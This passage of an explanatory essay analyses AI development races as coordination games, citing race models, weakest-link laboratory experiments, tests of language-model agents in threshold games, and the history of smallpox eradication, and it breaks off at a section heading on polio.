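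Treating "build" as a single act leaves out the choice of how carefully to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an older model of that choice. Each of n teams has a capability drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and picks a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each loser, where e is the teams' "enmity", so at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

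Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. It also raises the chance of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ/(en),

or at full safety if that figure is above 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity removes the danger completely for two teams and lowers it to 60% for five.

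Sharing the prize is one way to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a promise by every firm to give part of any enormous AI profits to good causes. If the winner gives away half, and every firm values a donated dollar at 80% of a dollar it wins, enmity falls from 1 to about 0.56. The two-team risk then drops from 50% to 10%. The firms could agree that the promise takes effect only if all of them sign, so that none risks giving alone. But Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts meant to enforce the promise.

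Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that once the market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though reaching it has a negative expected value. They also find that splitting the same resources among more firms shifts those resources from safety to speed, which makes a disaster more likely if any firm succeeds.

### Whether states face the same choice

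Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China are in an assurance game, which they call a "trust dilemma". They start from the assumptions of people who want America to race to build superintelligence: that it would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put survival first.

On those assumptions, a race is dangerous even for the state that is ahead. Its rival would see the project as an existential threat and might attack before it was finished. A system strong enough to defeat every army would also be the worst system to lose control of, and the rapid progress needed for a decisive advantage would leave little time to learn how to control it. Even if the state kept control of the system, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democracy. Both states should therefore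 prefer that neither builds such a system, and each should refrain if it trusts the other to refrain.

The argument depends on how much the countries trust each other. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance at least as bad as losing control, it will build. To change this decision, an agreement only has to bring the estimated chance that China will build below 10%. A 5% chance that building provokes a ruinous attack would raise that threshold to about 15%.

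Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification can be "far from perfect" and that fear of the race may be enough to enforce restraint. They are optimistic about verification because superintelligence projects need enormous data centres that satellites can see, though they admit that better algorithms could change this. They also assume that each government believes the other is rational and sees the danger. A government that thinks its rival is complacent about losing control has much less reason to trust it.

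Dasdan (2026) is more pessimistic. In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, he argues that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma if each developer gains by continuing regardless of what the others do, and all would be better off if everyone held back. Proof-checking software has verified the paper's theorems, but it cannot verify that real companies and governments have the payoffs the theorems assume. Dasdan disagrees with Katzke and Futerman about those payoffs.

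Developers' statements don't settle whether self-interest would lead them to match each other's restraint. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause, and Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world. They may well mean it, but a player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers mutual restraint to a race, and would say the same thing while planning to defect.

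### Two firms that can change speed

Developers can watch one another for years and adjust. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by Fudenberg and Koh, models this with two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed of development from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). The capability frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. The safety threshold is the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1.

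There is no risk while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, disaster can strike at any time, and the hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, never falls as the gap widens. Until a disaster, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB), where α > β > 0.

The two firms care only about their profits, and they discount future profits at a rate r. Each firm's own progress raises its profits by more than its rival's progress lowers them. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

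Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always develop at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level with the threshold develop at speed g, which keeps them level with it. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it. They summarise the danger of a race in a single number, the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual risks.

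| Effective hazard | Which patterns are equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

A racing firm's capability grows faster than a pacing firm's by 1 − g. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β) than if both pace. When the hazard is below that amount, both firms prefer to race and have nothing to coordinate. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − g)α. When the hazard is between these two amounts, both firms do better if both pace, but neither gains by slowing down against a rival that never will. When the hazard is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against such a rival.

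One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples sets α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = ½, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. These are the values of the two patterns to firms that start level with the threshold, as multiples of their initial rate of profit:

| Effective hazard | Both pace | Both race |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would gain 16% by pacing instead of racing, yet they can be stuck in a race. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 if it slows down alone, lets its rival catch up and then resumes racing, compared with 0.3448 if it races throughout. That is only about 1.5% less, but a firm that cares only about profit still won't slow down alone.

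Faster safety research makes pacing easier because it narrows the difference in speed. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and a constant hazard of 0.3 would then be enough to support pacing. More patient firms also pace more readily when risk grows with the gap, because the worst dangers of a race come later.

In the pacing equilibrium, a leader that slows down lets its rival draw level, so it would lose the lead that Amodei expects the United States to keep. If capability is already far enough above the threshold, the firms keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth and remaining exposed to disaster in the meantime.

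The model has only two firms, and it is not clear that the result would hold with ten. In a related model from *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), stopping is permanent and removes all future risk. One upper limit on how far firms will go in that model holds for any number of firms, provided each sees immediately when another stops. At that limit, the last firm left would want to stop, so the second-last can safely stop too, and so on back to the first. This reasoning requires every firm to be rational and to know that the others are.

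The assumption that disaster ends both firms' profits may make restraint look more attractive to them than it is. If only a third of disasters would ruin the firms and the rest would fall on other people, a constant hazard of 0.9 in the example would count as 0.3 for the firms, and they would race. Fudenberg and Koh point out that concern for the wider harm would push firms back toward restraint. Liability could do the same if the firms expected to survive and pay.

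### Progress that rivals cannot see

Fudenberg and Koh represent the gap between a firm's internal and public models as a lag between developing a model and deploying it. The rival sees nothing until deployment, so if the lag has length L, a firm that secretly races throughout it gains a lead of L(1 − g) before the rival can respond.

With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400. Secretly abandoning it is worth 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 units of time and 0.410 if the lag is 1 unit, so firms will keep pacing with the shorter lag but not with the longer one. Pacing survives lags of up to about 0.61 units, which are arbitrary and should not be read as years. Pacing fails at any lag in the low-hazard region and survives any lag in the high-hazard region.

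This is a strong argument for embedded evaluators, who could shorten the lag by reporting progress before deployment. It seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information about capabilities makes a race more dangerous. In their model, with μ and e equal to 1, the two-team risk rises from 50% to 67% if everyone knows everyone's capability. But those teams choose their safety level only once and cannot retaliate, so learning that a rival is close behind only encourages a team to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can punish a rival that speeds up, and the rival stays slow because it knows they will notice.

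Even so, *Racing to Ruin* finds a case in which better monitoring hurts. When firms aren't sure whether a rival would ever stop, faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting to see if the other stops first. At intermediate levels of trust, better monitoring can therefore eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and further improvement can restore it. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster occurs.

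### "Others will build it anyway"

The most common argument against restraint is that it would be useless because somebody else would go ahead. Fudenberg and Koh attribute versions of it to the investor Marc Andreessen, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Tyler Cowen. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner calling the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". Supporters of restraint say that every party's restraint is essential because one defector can ruin everything.

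Both arguments can follow from the same weakest-link rule. A developer's restraint makes a difference only if every other developer also refrains. If there are ten developers and each refrains with probability 0.5, the chance that the other nine all refrain is 0.2%. If the probability is 0.99, the chance is 91%. People who agree completely about the danger can therefore disagree about restraint because they expect different behavior from one another.

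Even if a rival is certain to build, a second developer's best choice depends on whether a second project adds to the danger and on how much worse it would be to let the rival win. The next table uses the earlier race payoffs, with winning worth 1 and a catastrophe −9. The chance that a given system is catastrophic is 20% in every row except the last.

| What the second developer believes | Its payoff if it builds | Its payoff if it refrains |
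|---|---|---|
| Only the first system matters, and losing is worth −1 | −1.8 | −2.6 |
| Each project adds its own risk, and losing is worth −1 | −3.2 | −2.6 |
| Each project adds its own risk, and losing is worth −5 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
| Any superintelligence is certain to be catastrophic | −9 | −9 |

The futility argument works in the first row, where a second project adds no danger and might win the prize. It fails in the second row, where the developer would do better to leave the race to its rival. It works again in the third, where the developer fears the rival's victory enough to accept the extra risk. In the last row, the argument is right that restraint is useless, but building is useless too. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger can't justify building by pointing to a rival's recklessness.

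If the rival would refrain, refraining is better in every row, because it yields 0, while building alone yields −1 in the first three rows and −9 in the last. So "they will build it anyway" is a reason to build only if the rival would build regardless of whether the second developer held back. Evidence that the rival is building now, while everyone else is building too, does not show that it would. If two developers are each racing because the other is, each is right that the other is racing, but both might stop if they could do so together.

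The claim that every party's restraint is essential also needs support, since it is true only if any defector would cause a catastrophe that nobody could stop or contain. Even then, being essential gives a developer a selfish reason to refrain only if the others are likely enough to refrain too. Barrett has studied the extreme case in disease eradication, where success can depend on the last country.

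Restraint can also be useful without being essential. If other developers' independent risks combine to 33%, one more developer with a 10% risk raises the total to about 40%. If that developer stops, it removes those 7 percentage points even though everyone else carries on. The developer may not benefit enough from this to give up its profits, but the public benefits, and a government could reasonably require it to stop.

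A developer that does not know what its rivals would do can make its restraint conditional on theirs. Katzke and Futerman suggest that one side promise to cooperate if the other does. If the race is an assurance game and the promise is believable, the other side has reason to accept. Hassabis's answer in January was close to such a promise, but he specified no date, no limit on development and no way for competitors to check whether he had kept it.

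## What people do in weakest-link experiments

Weakest-link games can have several equilibria, and economists cannot tell from theory alone which one people will reach, so they have paid volunteers to play the games. Hirshleifer expected people to free ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-shot rule. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction with pairs of players in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. When the players moved in turn, the results strongly supported it. When they chose at the same time, by sealed bid, they got only part of the way to the best outcome.

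### Fifteen people in a room

A year later, van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, reported what happened in groups of 14 to 16. In each of ten rounds, everyone privately chose a number from 1 to 7, with higher numbers standing for more effort. A player's pay in dollars was

0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest number anyone chose) − 0.10 × (own number).

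Devetag and Ortmann (2007), in *When and Why?*, a survey of such experiments, list the resulting payoffs:

| Own number | Lowest is 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.80 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | – | – |
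| 6 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.20 | – |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.30 |

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7. But a player who chooses 7 gets only 10 cents if anyone else chooses 1, while choosing 1 pays 70 cents whatever the others do. Suppose a player in a group of fifteen thinks each of the others will independently choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 has the higher expected payoff only if there is more than a 50% chance that all fourteen choose 7, so each of them must be about 95% likely to do so.

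In seven groups, the lowest number anyone chose was never above 4, and it never stayed above 1 for more than three rounds. In two groups it was 1 in every round. Van Huyck and colleagues then made effort free, and groups quickly climbed to 7. When effort cost money again, even groups that had reached 7 fell back to 1.

The collapse can happen even if nobody is selfish. *The Corona-Pandemic* (Caparrós and Finus, 2020) explains it by the possibility of mistakes, using the same payoffs in groups of eight. A player who chooses 2 instead of 1 gains 10 cents if none of the other seven chooses 1, and loses 10 cents otherwise. If each of the seven has a 5% chance of choosing 1 by mistake, the chance that none does is 70%, and choosing 2 gains money on average. If each has a 10% chance, the chance that none does falls to 48%, and choosing 2 loses money on average.

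### Pairs, and groups of more than three

Two people who played the van Huyck game together round after round reached 7, but people who met a new partner each round did not. Another experiment in Devetag and Ortmann's survey suggests why. Clark and Sefton offered pairs a safe option and a risky one that paid more only if the partner chose it too. In the first round, before anyone had seen a partner's choice, 60% of people took the risk if they were going to keep the same partner, but only 30% did if they were going to change partners. A person with a lasting partner has more reason to risk a loss early on, because taking the risk shows the partner that cooperation is possible.

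Groups of three have often done well too. In larger groups, effort usually falls quickly, and other experimenters have reproduced the collapse with groups of 6 to 14. For AI, it therefore matters who the players are. The United States and China seem to resemble a fixed pair, since each expects to deal with the other for decades. The six companies that agreed to the White House deadlines would already be a large group by laboratory standards.

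Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude that coordination failure is probably the exception, in the laboratory and outside it. They point out that the classic design lacks things people normally have, such as the chance to talk, watch one another and try a small step first. Groups do better when experimenters restore these. For example, groups tended to raise their effort gradually when they had 101 levels of effort to choose from instead of seven, and more rounds to play.

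One review of these experiments was qualitative because experimenters had changed too many details at once for a statistical meta-analysis. Its list of remedies for coordination failure is still useful, but several work best in small groups, and AI developers often cannot watch one another closely.

### Talk, fees and raises

Blume and Ortmann used the Van Huyck payoffs and let each player announce "I intend to play" a certain number before choosing. These announcements were not binding, but they helped groups reach the best outcome quickly. In this game, a person planning to choose 1 earns 70 cents whatever the others do, so that person gains nothing by tricking the others into choosing 7.

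Charging people to play has also worked. With a fee of 80 cents, anyone who pays and then chooses 1 is certain to lose 10 cents, so the others can infer that anyone who paid intends to choose a higher number. A costly commitment by an AI company might reassure rivals in a similar way, provided the company would regret the expense if it later abandoned restraint.

Brandts and Cooper (2006), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, tested whether higher rewards would raise effort. Participants in groups of four played employees of a firm. Each chose an effort level, and the lowest determined how well the firm did. The bonus for coordinating was low at first, and most groups settled into low effort. A higher bonus raised effort, but large increases worked no better than small ones. Once a group's effort had recovered, cutting the bonus did little to lower it.

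Perhaps the size of the raise didn't matter because the raise worked mainly as a signal. The blog post *Coordination (Games) in Organizations* (2006) quotes Brandts and Cooper, who report that virtually every employee tried harder after a raise, however small. They also report that if enough employees increased their effort sharply, the rest generally followed. A modest public reward that starts on the same day for all AI developers might therefore work as well as a generous one.

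The improvement lasted, which is surprising given how fast van Huyck's groups fell back when effort stopped being free. Brandts and Cooper's groups were much smaller. Their employees had also been choosing high effort while it still cost them something, which was probably more informative to their colleagues than choosing it for free would have been. In a later experiment, the two economists found that communication between managers and employees worked even better than money, according to a summary from the Barcelona School of Economics.

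### Starting small, and leaving people out

Large groups had never coordinated efficiently in these experiments, although large firms do in real life. In *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, Weber (2006) started with small groups, which coordinate more easily, and slowly added people who knew the group's history. Some of the large groups grown this way coordinated well, but none that started large did.

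Players can also sort themselves into groups. In the experiment reported in *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, people could leave groups and merge them, and large, efficient groups came to dominate most communities. Members learned not to panic at an occasional dip in effort, and doubters were eventually persuaded. However, bigger groups could earn more in this experiment, so people had a reason to let others in.

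People waiting to join one of Weber's groups could not lower its minimum, and neither could people who had left a group in the merger experiment. But an AI developer outside an agreement can still cause a catastrophe, so these results are weaker evidence than they seem for an AI agreement that starts with two or three parties and admits others as trust grows. Refusing to work with a careless developer protects the others only if it also deprives that developer of something it needs, such as chips.

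An experiment by Caparrós, Finus and colleagues comes closer to this situation, because outsiders' choices still counted. Groups of eight played for the van Huyck payoffs, but players could first offer to join a team. The team formed only if everyone who had offered then confirmed. Each member proposed a number, and the lowest proposal became every member's number. A member could therefore propose 7 without risk of being the only team member to pay for it.

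Players always started teams and confirmed them 90% of the time. The lowest number in the group was typically between 4 and 7, well above the usual result without teams, though it still averaged less than 7. Giving every member a veto helped, since nobody had to do more than the least willing member of the team. An AI treaty could copy this by having each state's limits take effect only when the others' do. The experimenters' software applied the team's number automatically, but a treaty would need inspectors to establish that the limits had taken effect.

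### When nobody knows how much is enough

In the experiments described so far, each increase in the lowest contribution improved the outcome slightly. A catastrophe may instead depend on whether people stay on the right side of a threshold. With climate change in mind, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg ran experiments in which ten people contributed to a common pool, and all of them lost a large sum if the total fell short of a threshold. When groups knew the threshold, 80% reached it, compared with 7% when they knew only that it lay somewhere in a wide range.

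This was a summation game. When players know the threshold, one of them may be able to see that the group will fail without their contribution. If the threshold is uncertain, each contribution only slightly changes the group's chance of success, so free riding becomes tempting again. In theory, a weakest-link group should cope better with uncertainty, because even then a player who gives less than the others noticeably lowers everyone's chances.

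A later experiment in Vienna, with 580 students in groups of ten, found the opposite. Each student had 20 tokens, and all ten lost €15 if their group missed the threshold. The required amount was either 15 tokens or an unknown number between 10 and 20. Under the weakest-link rule, every member had to give at least that amount, while under the summation rule, the group's total had to reach ten times that amount. The students played once without communicating, and once after announcing what they intended to give and what they thought the group should give. The table shows the average chance that a group reached the threshold.

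| | Known, no messages | Known, with messages | Uncertain, no messages | Uncertain, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 30% | 90% | 2% | 15% |
| Summation | 30% | 60% | 37% | 50% |

The weakest-link groups did best of all when they knew the threshold and could talk. They did far worse when the threshold was uncertain, even though their average contribution hardly changed. Only 5% of the students in the uncertain weakest-link game gave nothing after exchanging messages, but at that rate about 40% of ten-person groups will contain at least one such person (1 − 0.95¹⁰). In the experiment, 40% of the groups had a member who gave too little for any possible threshold. In the summation groups, others could make up for these people. Even a narrow range of possible thresholds, from 14 to 16 tokens, cut the weakest-link groups' chance of success to 46%.

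Each condition had only about ten groups, so the percentages are rough. The summation results also differ sharply from Barrett and Dannenberg's. The Vienna students mostly kept their promises, whereas people in one of the earlier experiments gave only about half of what they had pledged. Barrett and Dannenberg's players had first played five practice rounds, in which they may have seen others break their word.

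AI developers face at least as much uncertainty, since nobody knows how capable a system must be before it becomes uncontrollable, or even how likely each possible threshold is. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues found in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* that uncertainty did the most harm when players did not know the odds. Groups coped better if members signalled early that they were willing to contribute and share the burden fairly. Warnings can still be useful despite uncertainty, since people cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when there is none, according to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025).

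A treaty can replace an unknown danger point with a known legal limit, such as the 10²⁴ operations in MIRI's draft. This would give everyone the same number to meet, which is what the successful Vienna groups had. It would protect them only if the limit were below the actual danger point.

### AI agents as players

Language models seem much better than people at the basic weakest-link game. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026) had 41 open-weight models play it in groups of ten in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. Each agent chose an effort from 0 to 10 and received twice the group's lowest effort, minus its own effort, which is the same ratio of benefit to cost as in van Huyck's game. Play came close to the best possible outcome 64% of the time, compared with 2.4% in a public goods game where agents could gain by free riding. Prompting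 the agents to think about what the others were thinking helped across the six games in the study.

An agent playing with copies of itself has an unusual advantage, however, because the reasoning that leads it to choose a high number will probably lead the copies to choose one too. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested what happens when different models play together. Six players started with 40 units each and could put 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120 units, an equal share of 20 each, they all risked losing whatever they had kept.

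Groups of five agents running Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and one running Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reached the target in 11 of 30 games, while groups of six Gemini agents always reached it. The Qwen agent typically contributed its share for nine rounds and gave nothing in the tenth. If five Gemini agents give 20 each and the Qwen agent gives 18, the total is 118, two units short, and any agent could have made up the difference. This is a summation game, but when a group aims exactly at the target, the last round becomes a weakest-link game. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly more than their share, which could cover the shortfall. Developers who leave a margin of safety may likewise be able to withstand a small lapse by one of them.

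The agents showed little judgement about the danger when they cooperated. Four of the five models gave about the same amount at every level of risk above zero. By contrast, human groups in the original game reached the target half the time when the chance of losing everything was 90%, and never when it was 10%. Four of the models also gave when there was no risk, although this could only cost them money. Several correctly identified the strategy that would earn more but did not follow it. Huynh and colleagues tested only one model from each of five companies, and not the most capable ones, so other systems may behave differently.

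### When the defector can win

Players in van Huyck's experiment could earn at most $13 over ten rounds. If a group failed, each member still got 70 cents and the group could try again, whereas a catastrophe might leave no second chance. Repetition made the experiment more forgiving than the real problem, but the payoffs made cooperation harder in one way. A player who chose 1 was guaranteed a decent payment, which made it attractive to be cautious about the other players. A developer that expects to die if anyone builds superintelligence has no such safe option, and loses little by holding back even if others don't.

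The prize for being first is a more serious difference. If everyone else chooses 7, a player who drops to 1 earns 60 cents less, but an AI developer that breaks an agreement might win the race.

In one two-player game that Devetag and Ortmann describe, both players get 1,000 points if both take the risky option and 700 if both play safe. If only one plays safe, that player gets 900. A player who has decided to play safe therefore gains 200 points by persuading the other to take the risk, so a promise to take the risk is not good evidence that a player intends to. Experiments have confirmed that talk helps less in such games. A developer that secretly plans to race also benefits if its rivals pause, so these experiments are probably a better guide to AI negotiations than the success of messages in van Huyck's game.

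Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied a race that rewarded recklessness. Paired volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and brought a higher immediate payment. Players did not know exactly when the race would end. The more often a player chose the unsafe option, the greater the chance of a setback if that player won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

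People often chose the unsafe option, even when the maximum risk was 90%. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference. People's general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices, but their opponents' behaviour did. For a player who was level in the race and had just played safe, seeing the opponent choose the unsafe option multiplied the odds of an unsafe choice by about 1.8. Players tended to take more risks when they fell behind and fewer when they were ahead.

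These patterns came from exploratory analysis of 338 people's choices, after the planned tests had found no effect, so other researchers need to check whether they replicate. If they hold up, warnings about the size of the danger may do less to slow a race than evidence that the other side is slowing down. But real developers might be more careful than these volunteers, because they would also have a shared disaster to fear, whereas a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

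## What disease eradication shows about the last holdout

Governments have faced a real-world weakest-link problem in their campaigns to eradicate infectious diseases, because each campaign has had to succeed in every country, including those at war and those with hardly any health service. They eradicated smallpox in 1977 but are still trying to eradicate polio and Guinea worm after nearly forty years. The record of these campaigns is good evidence about who the last holdouts are and what gets them to finish.

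### The share of people who must be immune

The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when nobody is immune. For polio it is about 6. If a share p of the population is immune, only the other 1 − p can catch the disease, so each case leads to (1 − p)R₀ new ones. With 70% immune, a polio case leads to 1.8 others and the outbreak grows. With 85% immune it leads to 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. The dividing line is the critical share,

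1 − 1/R₀,

which is about 83% for polio. The R₀ of measles can be more than twice as high, which puts its critical share above 91%. Campaigns have to aim higher still if the vaccine fails in some people. If it works in 90% of those who receive it, health workers must vaccinate about 93% of the population to make 83% immune.

A country that reaches the critical share eliminates the disease within its borders, although travellers can still bring in cases. Eradication means that every country has eliminated it. Barrett (2003), in *Global Disease Eradication*, writes the condition for N countries as

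min(p₁, p₂, …, p_N) ≥ 1 − 1/R₀.

Suppose that 95% of people are immune to polio in four countries and 70% in a fifth. The average is 90%, but the virus survives in the fifth country. Raising immunity there to 84% would eradicate the virus, while raising it to 100% in the other four would not. This result depends on people mixing mostly with others in their own country. If everyone in the world mixed equally, only the world average would matter.

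Elimination is much more common than eradication. By June 2026, 63 countries had eliminated at least one neglected tropical disease, up from 42 at the end of 2020, according to WHO's *Progress against neglected tropical diseases requires sustained action* (2026). Smallpox is still the only human disease to have been eradicated. Miller, Barrett and Henderson warn in *Control and Eradication* that some officials use "elimination" to mean reducing a disease to an acceptable level, which would not eradicate it.

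### Why the last country may decline

As immunity in a population approaches the critical share, an unvaccinated person's risk of infection approaches zero. The last few people then have no selfish reason to accept even a small burden or a rare side effect. Barrett shows that if vaccination places any burden on people, voluntary vaccination falls short of eliminating the disease. Governments can close the gap with subsidies or compulsion. *Review of Poliovirus Transmission and Economic Modeling to Support Global Polio Eradication* describes a 2020 study that concluded polio eradication would need mandatory vaccination, but nobody can compel governments the way governments can compel people.

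A country can be in the same position as the last unvaccinated person. Suppose that nine of ten countries have eliminated a disease, but each still spends $3 million a year on vaccination in case travellers bring it back. In the tenth, the disease does $2 million of damage a year, and eliminating it would cost $60 million once. At a discount rate of 5%, saving $2 million a year for ever is worth only $40 million today, so the tenth country doesn't eliminate the disease. If it did, the other nine could stop vaccinating and together save $27 million a year, which is worth $540 million today. The world therefore forgoes total benefits of $580 million that would cost $60 million to obtain.

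The tenth country might have decided differently when its neighbours were still infected. If infections from abroad had raised its losses to $5 million a year, permanent freedom from the disease would have been worth $100 million. Once its neighbours had eliminated the disease, it had much less reason to act. In Barrett's model, this effect is strongest when diseases cross borders easily, and he notes that air travel and trade have made borders much more porous.

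The last country does not always decline. Barrett distinguishes four situations, assuming for simplicity that all countries are alike:

| When elimination is worth the cost to a country | What happens | What the world needs |
|---|---|---|
| Never, and the world would not gain from eradication either | Countries only control the disease | Nothing |
| Whatever other countries do | Every country eliminates it | Nothing |
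| Only if all the others have eliminated it | Either all eliminate it or none do | Coordination |
| Not even then, although the world would gain | Eradication fails | Enforcement or payment |

The coordination case is an assurance game, in which each country will finish if it is confident that the others will. The enforcement case is a prisoner's dilemma. The tenth country in the example would finish without outside pressure if the disease did $4 million of damage a year instead of $2 million, because finishing would then be worth $80 million to it.

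The difference matters because the World Health Organization (WHO) can adopt regulations against the spread of disease, but its constitution doesn't let it punish states that ignore them. It had adopted such regulations only twice by 2004, according to *Eradication versus control* (Barrett, 2004). It has had to rely on persuasion, including publicly naming countries and provinces that fall behind.

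### How smallpox nearly survived

Smallpox should have been easy to eradicate. It had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and one dose of a heat-stable vaccine protected people for years. Every country also stood to gain. In 1967 the disease killed 1.5 to 2 million people in poor countries, while rich countries that had already eliminated it paid to keep it out. The United States spent about $150 million on this in 1968, and nine Americans died from the vaccine, according to *Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the campaign's history (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, 1988).

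Governments were nevertheless slow to pay. The World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, unanimously backed eradication in 1959 but set aside no special funds for it. In 1966 it approved $2.4 million a year, about $50,000 for each country that needed a programme. Barrett reports that this budget passed by only two votes. Over the next seven years, all donors together gave less than $200,000 a year in cash.

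The campaign used about $98 million of international money, and the infected countries spent about $200 million of their own. Barrett's estimates of the return differ widely. The 2003 paper gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 90 to 1, the 2004 paper about 450 to 1, and *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) more than 400 to 1. To get the higher figure, Barrett divided the yearly saving by a discount rate of 3%, which gives its value today, and compared the result with international spending alone.

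| Estimate | Yearly saving | Discount rate | Cost counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett (2004) | $1.35 billion | 3% | $100 million | 450 to 1 |
| Miller and colleagues, international spending | $1.42 billion | 3% | $98 million | 483 to 1 |
| Miller and colleagues, all spending | $1.42 billion | 3% | $298 million | 159 to 1 |
| Possible basis of Barrett (2003) | $1.35 billion | 5% | $300 million | 90 to 1 |

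The last row is a reconstruction, because the 2003 paper does not list its inputs. A 5% discount rate and a cost that includes the infected countries' spending would produce a ratio of exactly 90. The higher ratios probably better reflect what eradication added, since Fenner and colleagues say that few infected countries had to spend significantly more than they were already spending to control smallpox.

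The United States could have paid the whole international bill and gained about fifty times what it spent. Eradication was a weakest-link good, but paying for it was close to a best-shot problem, which one rich country could have solved. Barrett suggests that the United States held back because it may have hoped others would share the cost, and because the gains were spread so widely among Americans that nobody lobbied hard for them. Donors also remembered a failed campaign against malaria that had cost more than $2 billion. Fenner and colleagues add that governments plan only three to five years at a time, and that prevention earns them little gratitude because nobody knows who would otherwise have fallen ill.

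### Helping countries that wanted to finish

India had a strong financial incentive to eliminate smallpox. By one estimate cited by Miller and colleagues, success would save the country $150 million a year, while the campaign cost about $17 million a year. India started a programme in 1959, a month after the World Health Assembly's vote, but it failed because the country lacked the necessary organisation and an effective strategy. Other poor countries also tried and failed.

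Smallpox eradication depended on outside help. Before 1967, WHO had about half a dozen medical officers working on it. It eventually had more than a hundred staff, who trained and advised tens of thousands of national workers. International money bought vaccine, vehicles and petrol, and in India some of it went to infected families of beggars so they could afford to stay in isolation. Sweden, and later other donors, gave extra money when the campaign needed it in the mid-1970s.

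Besides raising vaccination rates, the smallpox teams looked for outbreaks, isolated the patients and vaccinated the people around them. Smallpox spread slowly enough that these measures could partly make up for low immunity.

It also let the campaign recover from setbacks. Transmission stopped in what is now Bangladesh in 1970, but refugees brought smallpox back after the war of independence, and the country did not eliminate it again until 1975. Ethiopia contained its last outbreak in August 1976, but by then refugees fleeing civil war had carried the disease into Somalia. Experienced staff from many countries went to Somalia, where the last endemic case occurred in October 1977.

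Somalia had a government that could help eradicate smallpox, but that government fell in 1991, which suggests that a weak link can become weaker while other countries wait for it. In 2007, Barrett wrote in Resources that smallpox eradication would probably fail if the world had to attempt it then.

### Polio: conflict, refusal and a vaccine that can mutate

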